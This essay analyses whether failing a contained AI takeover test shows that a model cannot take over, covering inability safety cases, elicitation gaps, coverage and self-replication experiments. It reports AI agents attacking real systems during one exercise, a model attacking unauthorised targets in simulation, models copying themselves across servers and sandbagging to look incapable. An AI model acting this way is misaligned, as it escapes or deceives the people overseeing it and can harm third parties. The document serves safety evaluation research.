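# Whether an AI that fails a contained takeover test could still take over in the real world

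## What a contained takeover test measures

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. A program that spread to thousands of machines, earned or stole the money to rent more, and evaded every attempt to shut it down would be much of the way to a takeover. Locking a customer out of an account would not bring a chatbot close to one, because a support worker could restore access the same afternoon.

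No one has observed an AI takeover, so the evidence on whether a given model could carry one out is indirect, and much of it comes from tests. In an early account of such testing at the nonprofit ARC, which worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, Barnes described the ability of interest as gaining resources and evading human oversight without help. ARC tried to elicit that ability in a controlled environment, with researchers supervising anything dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading developers now test new models for abilities that could help an AI escape human control. The report lists deception, persuasion and self-replication among these abilities.

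Developers can cite a model's failure on a takeover test as evidence that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. As an example for current models, it sketches an inability argument, which rests on the claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Whether failing the test supports that claim depends on further premises about the test and the world outside it.

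### The setting, the model and the effort

A toy environment is a contained, simplified setting in which evaluators ask a model to attempt a takeover or part of one. A typical example is a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, services and vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges in which the model starts with some access and attempts a series of attack steps. As of July 2026, these ranges had no live defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

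Capability is what a model can do if it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A locksmith who can open the neighbour's front door but never does has the capability without the propensity.

A model's capability may not show until someone works to bring it out. This work, called capability elicitation, can involve a better prompt, more computation, a better scaffold or further training. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, and it can greatly affect results even on harmless tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a puzzle game on which no leading model had got past the first level with the benchmark's official software. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it ran in software that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its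 history when that grew long.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen kind of task. An evaluator who suspects that a general-purpose model can hack better than it did in the test might train it on solved hacking exercises and then test it again.

### Testing takeover in parts

Evaluators mostly test pieces of a takeover, such as breaking into a network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The last step, "full network takeover", involves only the computers of one small invented company.

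The AI Security Institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs, and its median solve took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The range still had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Some tests don't use a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, where GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the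 Hard tier and none of the Elite tier above it.

Another part of takeover ability is completing long projects without help. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, measures this with software tasks, but its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating.

The third common test is self-replication. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told models to break into a vulnerable server, extract its login details and install a working copy of a language model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%. Those two installed Alibaba's Qwen instead of copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, copied itself in 33% of runs.

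This experiment comes closer to a whole takeover than a test of one skill does, because the team also let the copies keep spreading. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It hacked a server in the United States and started a copy there, that copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached India, all in 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help. Then the team stopped it. Each server had one easy flaw, no defences, and a graphics processor big enough to run the model. The team also supplied every target, so no copy had to find one on the open internet. Air and colleagues think finding targets is probably the main bottleneck. The experiment also did not test the hardest part of the definition, which is keeping power when people are trying to take it back.

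*Releasing TakeOverBench.com* presents TakeOverBench as a benchmark for AI takeover, but the project splits takeover scenarios into the abilities each would need, such as long-horizon planning and political strategy, and tracks how models score on existing tests of those abilities.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to self-replicate by combining its success rates on the sub-tasks that could make up the process. Such estimates need care because a model can usually succeed at most steps and still rarely complete them all. Air and colleagues found that the larger model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, succeeded at every step but one in at least 75% of the runs that reached that step, but only 19% of runs reached the end.

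On a second server in the same experiment, however, 107 of 114 runs gained full control of the machine, although only 90 had completed the login step that the researchers had placed before it. The flaw on that server let the model run commands directly, so it could skip the login. If the researchers had tested logging in as a separate skill, they would have recorded some failures that didn't affect the outcome. A low score on one step is evidence that a model would fail the whole task only if the model can't bypass that step.

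In early 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy called for tests with better construct validity, meaning that high scores should go with strong real-world performance and low scores with weak real-world performance. An argument that an AI is incapable of takeover because it failed a test depends entirely on low scores indicating weak real-world performance. Low scores on self-replication tests are hard to interpret. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares two studies from 2025, counting the one by Pan and colleagues as evidence that AI systems can self-replicate and the one by Black and colleagues as evidence that they cannot. Pan's group gave a model direct access to the target machine and scored the whole act of copying, while Black's group scored the component skills separately. The groups also used different models, so test design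 may not explain the whole disagreement, but the review advises caution about applying either result to the real world.

### Why nobody can stage the whole thing

A takeover is by definition irreversible, but whatever happens in a contained test ends when the operators switch the machines off. A model that succeeded in the test would have beaten only the simulated people and institutions that the test's designers wrote. A realistic test would need to simulate how banks, governments, security agencies and the public would respond to the AI's moves over months or years, and nobody knows how to write those responses in advance. Running the test in the real world would create the danger it is meant to rule out.

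Even small steps towards realism can go wrong. In one exercise, the AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access to match the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems, and the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "sustained action against real people". The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its internet controls and began monitoring runs in real time before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which is sensible but also takes away tools that a real attacker would have.

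### Whether it could and whether it would

People often confuse whether a model could take over if it tried with whether it would try. The AI Security Institute has tested GPT-6 Astra on a version of each question. In Zero Energy, the institute told the model to break into a network and recorded whether it got in. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute gave the model a simulated cyber exercise and watched whether it would attack unauthorised targets. The model did, and more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

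A model may have an ability without showing any tendency to use it. Air and colleagues cite figures from the institute in which measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while the institute saw no model attempt it spontaneously. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier studies for mainly examining whether agents could copy themselves when told to. They instead put agents under working pressures, and according to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models then tried to copy themselves.

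A contained takeover test measures what an AI could do if it tried. This is useful to evaluators because a model that clearly can't take over won't do so, however hostile it is and whoever is giving it orders, so its motives matter much less. Motives are also very hard to test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, note that evaluators can tempt a model with a chance to misbehave unseen, but that good behaviour proves little, because a sophisticated model may recognise the trap. They think the field lacks even a theoretical approach to measuring what a model is inclined to do in novel situations. Telling a model to do something and counting how often it succeeds looks straightforward by comparison. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described the labs' current practice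 as deeming a model safe because it was unable to take dangerous actions.

### What a success shows and what a failure leaves open

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart call a lower bound on its ability. They argue that failure does not establish an upper bound, a level that the model's ability does not exceed. A model may fail because it lacks the skill, but also because the prompt was poor, the budget was too small, the environment was broken, or it did not really try.

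Recent tests provide examples of most of these. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports the institute's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the units of text by which evaluators measure a model's budget) or different prompting. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial machinery. By May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* was reporting 3 solves in 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* attributes these solves to a newer version, so they don't prove that the April model had the ability all along.

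Models sometimes fail a test because of the equipment. In the self-replication experiment, when a willing model broke into the server but didn't finish the copy, Air and colleagues usually traced the failure to a file transfer that timed out, or to the model running out of room in its context window, the amount of text it can hold at once. One of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs at Zero Energy stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The institute excluded that run, but a careless scorer would have counted it as a failure.

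A capability test can also reflect a model's propensity, because the score depends on how hard the model tries. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts at the first server. Air and colleagues excluded those refusals and reported a success rate of 19%. Over all 124 runs, the rate would have been 7%, which combines inability with unwillingness. Refusals are visible in the record, but when a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the record looks like incompetence.

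A model that is capable of succeeding can also fail every run by chance. GPT-5 failed all 47 of the runs it did not refuse. If its true success rate were 1% and the runs were independent, the probability of 47 straight failures would be 0.99^47, or about 62%. Over 500 runs, the same model would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Successes need careful interpretation too. A configuration mistake in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so their results show what they can do from a foothold inside a network but give much less evidence about whether they can get in from outside. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of using such models for cyber defence, warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real work. Both cases raise doubts about how far a demonstrated ability extends, whereas a failure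 leaves doubt about whether the ability is missing at all. The score alone cannot settle that, so the evaluator has to rule out the prompt, the budget, the equipment and the effort as explanations for the failure.

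## The inference and the premises it needs

The argument from a failed test has two premises. The first is that if the AI could take over in the real world, it would have passed the test. The second is that it did not pass. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that the AI could not take over in the real world. The test record establishes the second premise but does not support the first, and most of the disagreement is about the first.

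Test scores and real abilities come in degrees, so a version with probabilities is more useful. A model has many strategies it could carry out in the world, such as stealing money to rent computers or talking an official into handing over access. Each strategy has some probability of success. Let R be the highest of these probabilities. Evaluators want to know R, but they can't measure it without letting the model try. What they have is a score, s, the share of test runs in which the model succeeded. The score puts a limit on R only if four premises hold:

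1. Coverage: every strategy the model could carry out in the world has a counterpart in the test that is at least as likely to succeed.
2. Elicitation: the evaluators got the model to within a margin d of the best it could do on the test.
3. Sampling: the score is at most e below the success rate the model would show over an endless series of identical runs.
4. Stability: the model and its resources stay as they were during the test.

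Call the best success rate the model could reach on the test B, and the rate it really has under the evaluators' setup A. By coverage, the model's best real strategy has a counterpart in the test that works at least as often, so R ≤ B. By elicitation, B ≤ A + d. By sampling, A ≤ s + e. Putting the three together gives

R ≤ s + d + e

Assuming that the model stays the same after the test doesn't change the calculation, but the result holds only for the model as tested. If someone later gives the model new tools or trains it further, it gains strategies that the test didn't cover.

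Suppose a model fails all 100 of its runs, so that s is zero. If its true success rate were 3%, it would fail 100 times in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, so the evaluators can set e at 3 percentage points with about 95% confidence. Suppose they also believe that better prompts and further training would have added at most 10 points. Then the model's true success rate, even with those improvements, is at most 13%. Even after 100 failures, a limit of 13% is far too high to call safe for an event that people could not undo.

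If the model failed 3,000 runs instead of 100, e would fall to 0.1 points, but d would still be 10 because the extra runs would repeat the same prompts in the same scaffold. The margin d is a limit on the elicitation gap, the difference between the ability a test showed and the ability the model could have shown. To set d, evaluators need to know something about performance they didn't observe.

The formula has no number for coverage, but it gives no limit if coverage fails, because a single real strategy without a counterpart in the test could have any chance of success. A test that is easier than the real world in every respect more than satisfies coverage, so an AI's failure in an undefended network is stronger evidence than its failure in a well-guarded one.

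### How published safety arguments fill in the premises

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the inability argument in six steps. It compares the argument to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant.

The argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system. The red team lists strategies by which the AI, or people using it, could cause a catastrophe if nobody restricted it. It then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that an AI that fails them can't carry out the strategies either. For example, one strategy is for the AI to survive and copy itself on the internet at a profit until it has built up a significant amount of money. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, using a web browser. Next, the developers show that the AI fails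 the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and that fine-tuning would reliably bring out the ability if the AI had it. They also argue that the AI will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Finally, they show that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI.

The list of strategies, the proxy tasks and the red team's skill all support the coverage premise. The two claims about fine-tuning support the elicitation premise, and the claim that the AI will remain incapable is the stability premise. No step is devoted to sampling, but this is a small omission because evaluators can fix it by running the test more often.

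The requirement on the red team is the most useful addition because it judges coverage by comparing the evaluators with the attackers, and the evaluators might do worse. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies, so they ask only that the team be "sufficiently competitive". For human attackers, judging this means estimating who they are, what resources they have and how motivated they are. For an AI that invents its own plans, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing how well it plans. But that is another capability test, and drawing a conclusion from a low score on it requires the same premises as before.

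*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that evaluators can also argue indirectly that a model is incapable of a dangerous act, by showing that it lacks a skill the act requires. For manipulation, the skills might be situational awareness (understanding that it is an AI and what setting it is in), strategic planning, and a grasp of what other people believe. Coverage is then the claim that every route to the harm requires the missing skill. In the self-replication experiment, logging in was not a required skill, because models could skip it.

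Clymer and colleagues outline many kinds of catastrophe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers only cyberattacks, but in much more detail. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The paper breaks this claim down into risk models, each of which names an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, an AI helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.

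For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, in this case capture-the-flag challenges in which the solver has to break into a system and recover a hidden string. The developer then chooses the evaluation settings, in which the model might work alone, work with some human oversight, or help novices attempt the tasks. A model counts as incapable if, in every setting, it fails to lift the non-expert to the apprentice's score.

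Comparing the AI's score with an apprentice's gives the result some meaning outside the test, especially if researchers have real apprentices attempt the same challenges. Goemans and colleagues also save effort by testing only the "easiest" risk models. They reason that if the AI can't manage the least sophisticated attacks, it probably can't manage harder ones. This reasoning works if tasks that are harder for people are also harder for the AI. For takeover, no one has established which route would be easiest for an AI.

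Each time the template splits a claim into parts, it adds a claim that the list of parts is complete. Some of these completeness claims have no evidence behind them. For instance, Goemans and colleagues assume that a model's abilities can stay hidden only through too little effort by the evaluators or sandbagging by the model. They acknowledge this, and suggest that uncertainty over completeness is perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

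They also accept that no one can test for kinds of attack that don't exist yet. They propose watching for novel attacks after release, revising the safety case when one appears, and taking the system offline in an emergency. They note that harm could occur before the people monitoring the system can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. The plan is even weaker against takeover, because taking the system offline works only while people can still switch it off.

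The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, which accompanied the paper, points out that evaluators rely on this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe. A developer who calls a model safe because it scored low makes all the same assumptions without listing them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend the inability argument to a model that is itself the adversary. They propose reusing much of the evidence about human misuse, arguing that if a skilled person can't do serious harm with a model's hacking ability, the model probably can't do it alone either. This spares developers from building a second set of tests, but it assumes that a skilled person can do at least as much with the model as the model can do alone.

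Shah and colleagues also describe an argument specific to misaligned models. To pursue a hidden goal, a model has to understand its situation, see that gaining power or hiding its aims would help, and act subtly enough to avoid notice. If it can't do these things, developers don't need to list every kind of harm it might cause, so the argument depends much less on coverage. But models will probably gain these abilities before the more specific dangerous ones. The argument would then stop applying early, so Shah and colleagues say developers can't rely on it alone.

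*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) makes a similar distinction between being unable to scheme (covertly pursue misaligned goals) and being unable to cause harm. It adds that a person could train a model to carry out a plan the model could never have devised. Someone could also order a model to attempt a takeover, so showing that the model can't scheme would not show that it can't take over.

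The same paper divides coverage into three assumptions: that the developers have thought of every relevant capability, that they have a test for each one, and that the tests are realistic enough to predict behaviour in deployment. Each can fail while the others hold. A very realistic cyber range, for example, gives little evidence about a model whose best route to power is persuading people.

In the DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues see "no clear boundary" at which evaluators should stop elicitation, because there is always some further way to improve a model's score. For misuse, they suggest matching what a motivated attacker would do. Going further would be more cautious, but they think it would probably waste effort that could do more for safety elsewhere. This gives d a practical meaning, because evaluators only have to worry about abilities that an attacker could bring out. When the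 model acts for itself, there is no attacker whose budget could set the standard.

### How far a failure should move the estimate

No one is certain of all four premises, but an evaluator can still treat the failed test as evidence and ask how much it should lower the probability that the model is capable of takeover.

Suppose that before the test the evaluators put the probability that a model could take over in the real world at 20%, and that a model without this ability always fails the test. Of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. If the test misses 10% of the capable models, 20 of them fail along with the 800 incapable ones, so the probability that a model that failed is capable is 20 in 820, or about 2.4%. If the test misses half of the capable models, 100 of the 900 failures come from capable models, and the probability is about 11%. If the test misses all of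 them, all 1,000 models fail and the probability stays at 20%.

In general, with a starting probability p and a miss rate m, the probability that a model is capable after it has failed is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The model fails the test in all three cases, but the failure is strong evidence of incapability in the first and no evidence in the last. The only difference is how often the test would miss a capable model. Poor elicitation raises that rate, and so does leaving the model's best strategy out of the test.

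The result also depends on the starting estimate. Evaluators who began at 80% would still estimate about 29% after a failure on the test with the 10% miss rate. A second test helps if it misses models for different reasons. If two independent tests each miss 10% of capable models, failures on both would lower the 20% estimate to about 0.25%. If both tests use the same weak scaffold, however, the second will probably miss a capable model that the first missed, so the second failure adds little evidence.

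Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Suppose, to be cautious, that a capable model would certainly cause one. For a single test to lower the probability from 20% to 0.1%, it could miss at most about 1 in 250 capable models. No one has measured the miss rate of a takeover test, because that would require a set of models known to be capable of takeover. Evaluators have to guess it from results on easier tasks and from how thorough the testing was.

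Some testers describe conditions that don't suggest a low miss rate. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some had only days to study a model before release, where they used to have weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits, which prevents large or thorough evaluations. A reader can't tell from a score of zero alone whether the test was hurried or careful.

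Probabilities can also be used to estimate how likely it is that the argument's premises are all true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and leave probabilities to later work. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied probabilities to a small fragment of the template with seven parts. If the conclusion needs every part and the parts are independent, confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidences in the parts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. With lower illustrative figures, including 60% for one piece of evidence, the product was 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part, gave 0%.

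The same arithmetic applies to coverage, elicitation, sampling and stability. An evaluator who is 90% sure of each, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold. To be 95% sure of all four, the evaluator would need to be about 98.7% sure of each.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is incapable of taking over, but the model may still be incapable. The 34% is therefore not the chance that the model can take over. This calculation measures how far a decision-maker can rely on the argument, while the earlier one estimates whether the model can take over. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers might increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with several different arguments, so that it doesn't depend on every part of a single argument.

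### Whether failure can ever give an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart deny that failure sets an upper bound on a model's ability. Their main reason is that current methods measure ability by observing what a model does, which gives evaluators no principled way to tell whether they have brought out its best. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt. The elicitation gap on the original test was therefore at least 66 percentage points, and evaluators could not have known this from the 5% score. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn a missing skill during a task from the information available to it.

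They are less pessimistic about misuse, where evaluators only have to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities. This is possible in principle, but they don't think current evaluations achieve it. A misaligned model acting alone is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

This conflicts directly with Shah and colleagues' reuse of misuse evidence. The disagreement is about whether a model could elicit more capability from itself than a skilled person could. DeepMind's assumption that it could not is reasonable for a model that depends on people to write its prompts and build its scaffold, but harder to defend for one that can do this work itself. Such a model may also need less help to perform well in a test, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, but this makes its failures more informative only if it was trying to succeed.

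Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a mathematical argument for the same side. In a test for colour blindness, a person with full colour vision can fake colour blindness by giving the same answer for red and green, but a colour-blind person can't fake full colour vision, because they will give the same answer for two cards that look identical to them. Mahran proves more generally that an evaluator watching a model's behaviour can establish that it is able to draw some distinction, but can't establish that it is unable to unless the model cooperates. No test of behaviour can detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one, however hard the evaluators try to elicit its abilities.

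The proof rules out certainty, but some failures can still be more informative than others. It doesn't address whether a given model can work out the imitation, and a very weak model probably can't. It also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a model needs for a task but which may not be enough to complete it. The inability argument is compatible with the proof if it includes cooperation as a premise, which Mahran says any safety case based on behaviour alone must do. Goemans and colleagues already do this when they ask developers to rule out sandbagging.

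The researchers who developed the inability argument think that failure can be strong evidence when the model is far below the danger level. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a "margin of safety" by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. If it fails those too, it would have to improve a great deal before it became dangerous, so evaluators can tolerate a large error in d. They rate the maximum strength of such evidence as strong, meaning that it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. They give GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The AI Security Institute considers its template "good and indicative" for systems with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence should fall as test results approach the danger thresholds.

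Part of this dispute is about how much future improvement a "bound" must allow for. A developer might claim that the model is incapable with today's scaffolds, with next year's, or with any scaffold anyone could build. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolding and prompting, along with a limited amount of further training. The bound holds only until improvements use up this allowance, and then the developer has to prepare a new safety case. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is strongest against a claim about every possible scaffold.

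The other issue is how low the risk must be. The same sketch treats a system as unacceptable if it has a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose again that a capable model would certainly cause such an event within the year. Evaluators who initially put the chance that the model was capable at 20% would need a test that missed no more than about 1 capable model in 2.5 million, and no one could show that a test was that reliable. By this standard, Barnett and Thiergart are right that a model's failure on the test does not provide a bound. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits on risk because they think no one can yet evaluate them reliably. If a developer needs only good reason to think that a model is well short of the danger level, failure by a wide enough margin can provide that reason.

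The example of GPT-2 supports takeover testing less than it seems to, because people know how little GPT-2 can do at anything and would have put its chance of taking over close to zero before any test. Sometimes a system's design is enough to show that it lacks a capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example that GPT-2 can't process audio, which is clear from its architecture and training data. The paper warns that this kind of reasoning gets harder with more autonomous systems, because they might acquire the tools they lack.

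Even if the two sides agreed on a margin and probability, they would disagree about whether anyone can put a trustworthy limit on d for a highly capable model. Goemans and colleagues would have evaluators keep refining prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the gains tail off, while following public leaderboards for new techniques. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that gains can tail off because the evaluators have run out of ideas. The Naptime result supports this reply, since a new scaffold greatly improved the performance of a model that others had already tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

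For a model far below the danger level, this disagreement may not affect the decision, because the model would still be below that level even if d were off by a large amount. The margin for error shrinks as models improve, so Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as weak for very powerful systems. They expect that an AI able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, by economic value, could probably also copy itself across the internet at a profit.

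## Whether the test is easier than the world or only smaller

Whether a test satisfies the coverage premise depends on how hard the test is and how much of the world it contains. Evaluators who call a test "simplified" may mean that they removed obstacles, which makes a failure stronger evidence that the AI would also fail in the real world, or that they removed opportunities, which makes a failure weaker evidence.

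A test is easier than the real world when it lacks obstacles that the model would face there. Evaluators may leave out the security team, supply hacking tools, state the goal exactly and confirm each success immediately. A model that can't break into a network under those conditions would almost certainly do worse against the same network with a security team defending it and nobody telling the model whether it was making progress.

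A test is smaller than the world when it lacks routes to takeover that the model could use in the real world. A simulated network usually has no staff to deceive, no money to steal and no other AI systems that might help. It also runs far less software than a real company, so it has fewer flaws to exploit. Failing the test is no evidence about whether the model could succeed by the missing routes.

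Most tests are both easier and smaller than the real world. The AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range was easier because it had no security team, and smaller because it had no real users or cloud systems. A single omission can also have both effects. Leaving out security staff removes the people who watch for intruders, but it also removes their accounts, which reach every machine. An attacker who tricks a staff member may do better than one in a network with no security staff. Similarly, a model given an exact goal doesn't have to work out what is worth taking, but it has no reason to look for an easier way to gain as much.

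### How a 1% result can hide a 20% risk

Suppose evaluators build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it. The model gets in with stolen login details in 1% of its runs. The real company has a security team that catches most misuse of stolen logins, so the same method would work there only 0.2% of the time. But the real company also has employees, whom the test left out, and the model can persuade one of them to let it in on 20% of attempts.

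| Route | Success in the test | Success in the real network |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login details | 1% | 0.2% |
| Persuading an employee | not in the test | 20% |
| Best available route | 1% | 20% |

The evaluators would report 1%, but the true figure is about 20%. (If the model can try both routes and the attempts are independent, its chance is 1 − 0.998 × 0.8, or 20.2%.) The test overstated the model's chances with stolen logins by a factor of five, so the evaluators would be right that it was easier than the real world in that respect. But an attacker will use whichever route works best, so the test still understates the overall risk. Running it more often would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

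Making the test more realistic could increase the error. If the evaluators added a security team as good as the real one, their result would fall from 1% to 0.2%, further from the truth. A crude version of the missing route would help more. With a simulated employee who gave in 30% of the time, they would report about 30%, which is too high but safer than an underestimate.

The simulated employee has to be at least as easy to persuade as a real one, and evaluators would struggle to check this. Some persuasion studies use real people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes experiments that measured people's political attitudes before and after they talked to AI models. Larger models were more persuasive, and further training aimed at persuasion made more difference than size. But a volunteer risks nothing by changing an opinion in a study, while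 an employee who gives a stranger access could lose their job. On the other hand, the employee may think the request is routine, in which case the model only has to sound like a colleague. A study of political attitudes doesn't show which of these matters more.

### What makes a proxy task valid

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that failing a proxy task shows that an AI can't do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The 1% test violates this condition. The argument fails if the AI has an alternative path that the testers didn't anticipate. In the example, the model could enter the company without stolen logins, so its failure with them proved little.

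A correlation between passing the test and being able to take over isn't enough to show that an AI that fails the test couldn't take over. People who can parallel park can usually drive, but a thief who is hopeless at parking can still drive a car away. Similarly, a benchmark score may rise with a model's general ability and be useful for comparing models without measuring anything an attack requires.

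Barnett and Thiergart treat this condition separately from the need to consider every way an AI could cause harm. Evaluators can identify the right danger and still choose a proxy the AI could bypass. For instance, a team worried about a model stealing money might test whether it can break a bank's encryption, although a thief would more likely trick a customer into transferring the money.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could potentially justify the condition for misuse by people. Evaluators would have to understand the methods of attack as well as the attackers do. That probably takes a lot of specialist knowledge, but the knowledge exists. Investigators have records of past break-ins, and experienced hackers can explain which steps they have never managed to skip. In their follow-up paper, Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not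 match a well-resourced state with specialised expertise. Evaluators would also have trouble finding out how good they needed to be, because states classify their abilities.

It isn't clear to them how anyone could justify the condition for an AI acting on its own. Such a system might exploit weaknesses in "inhuman ways" that require no skill at the proxy task. They suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people would miss. Experts on human attackers can say which steps a person would need, but that is weak evidence about what a system with different strengths would need.

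Despite this argument, some requirements apply to every strategy, including inhuman ones, because they follow from how the world works. For example, an AI can't hold on to power if people switch off every computer it runs on. But a test measures only one way of meeting a requirement, such as renting a server under a false name. To conclude anything from a failure, the evaluator has to claim that the AI couldn't meet the requirement another way, which brings back the problem of strategies that nobody has thought of.

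Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and to have outside experts review the justifications. For high-risk systems, they would halt development unless the assumptions held with very high probability. They would still run the tests, and object only to developers citing the results as proof of safety when nobody has justified the assumptions.

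### When failing one part rules out the whole

An AI needs only one working route to takeover, so failing a test of one component rules out takeover only if every route depends on that component.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from 2025, tests components of self-replication. It has 20 evaluations, and the institute's trends report gives results for 11 of them. These cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The tasks include buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

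The rise in self-replication scores from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 comes from these 11 evaluations, and two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to those machines. The UK AI Security Institute judged that they were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where a model would have to complete several actions in sequence without being noticed. It also warned that the tasks are simplified, so success at them does not guarantee success in the real world.

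That warning is about the tasks being easier than the real world. Failure at one of them is reassuring only if a takeover requires the skill it tests, and a model could do without most of these skills.

A model that can't pass an identity check can't rent a server, even under a false name, but it might still break into one, as the models in Air and colleagues' experiment did. A model whose weights are public can simply download them, and Claude Opus 4.6 got around the lack of its own weights by installing Qwen instead. It's debatable whether this counts as self-replication, but helpers that aren't copies of itself might be enough for an AI seeking power.

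Keeping access to a machine matters less if copies spread quickly. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each hop in the chain of copies took about 54 minutes. If defenders took three hours to find and delete each copy, each one could make three more at that pace before it was deleted, and the total would grow. The pace would probably be much slower against defended targets that the model had to find for itself. Even so, an evaluator can't rule out spread from a low persistence score without also knowing how fast the model copies itself and how fast people can remove the copies.

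An AI might not need to replicate if its developer already runs it on thousands of machines. RepliBench would then test a skill that the easiest route to takeover doesn't require.

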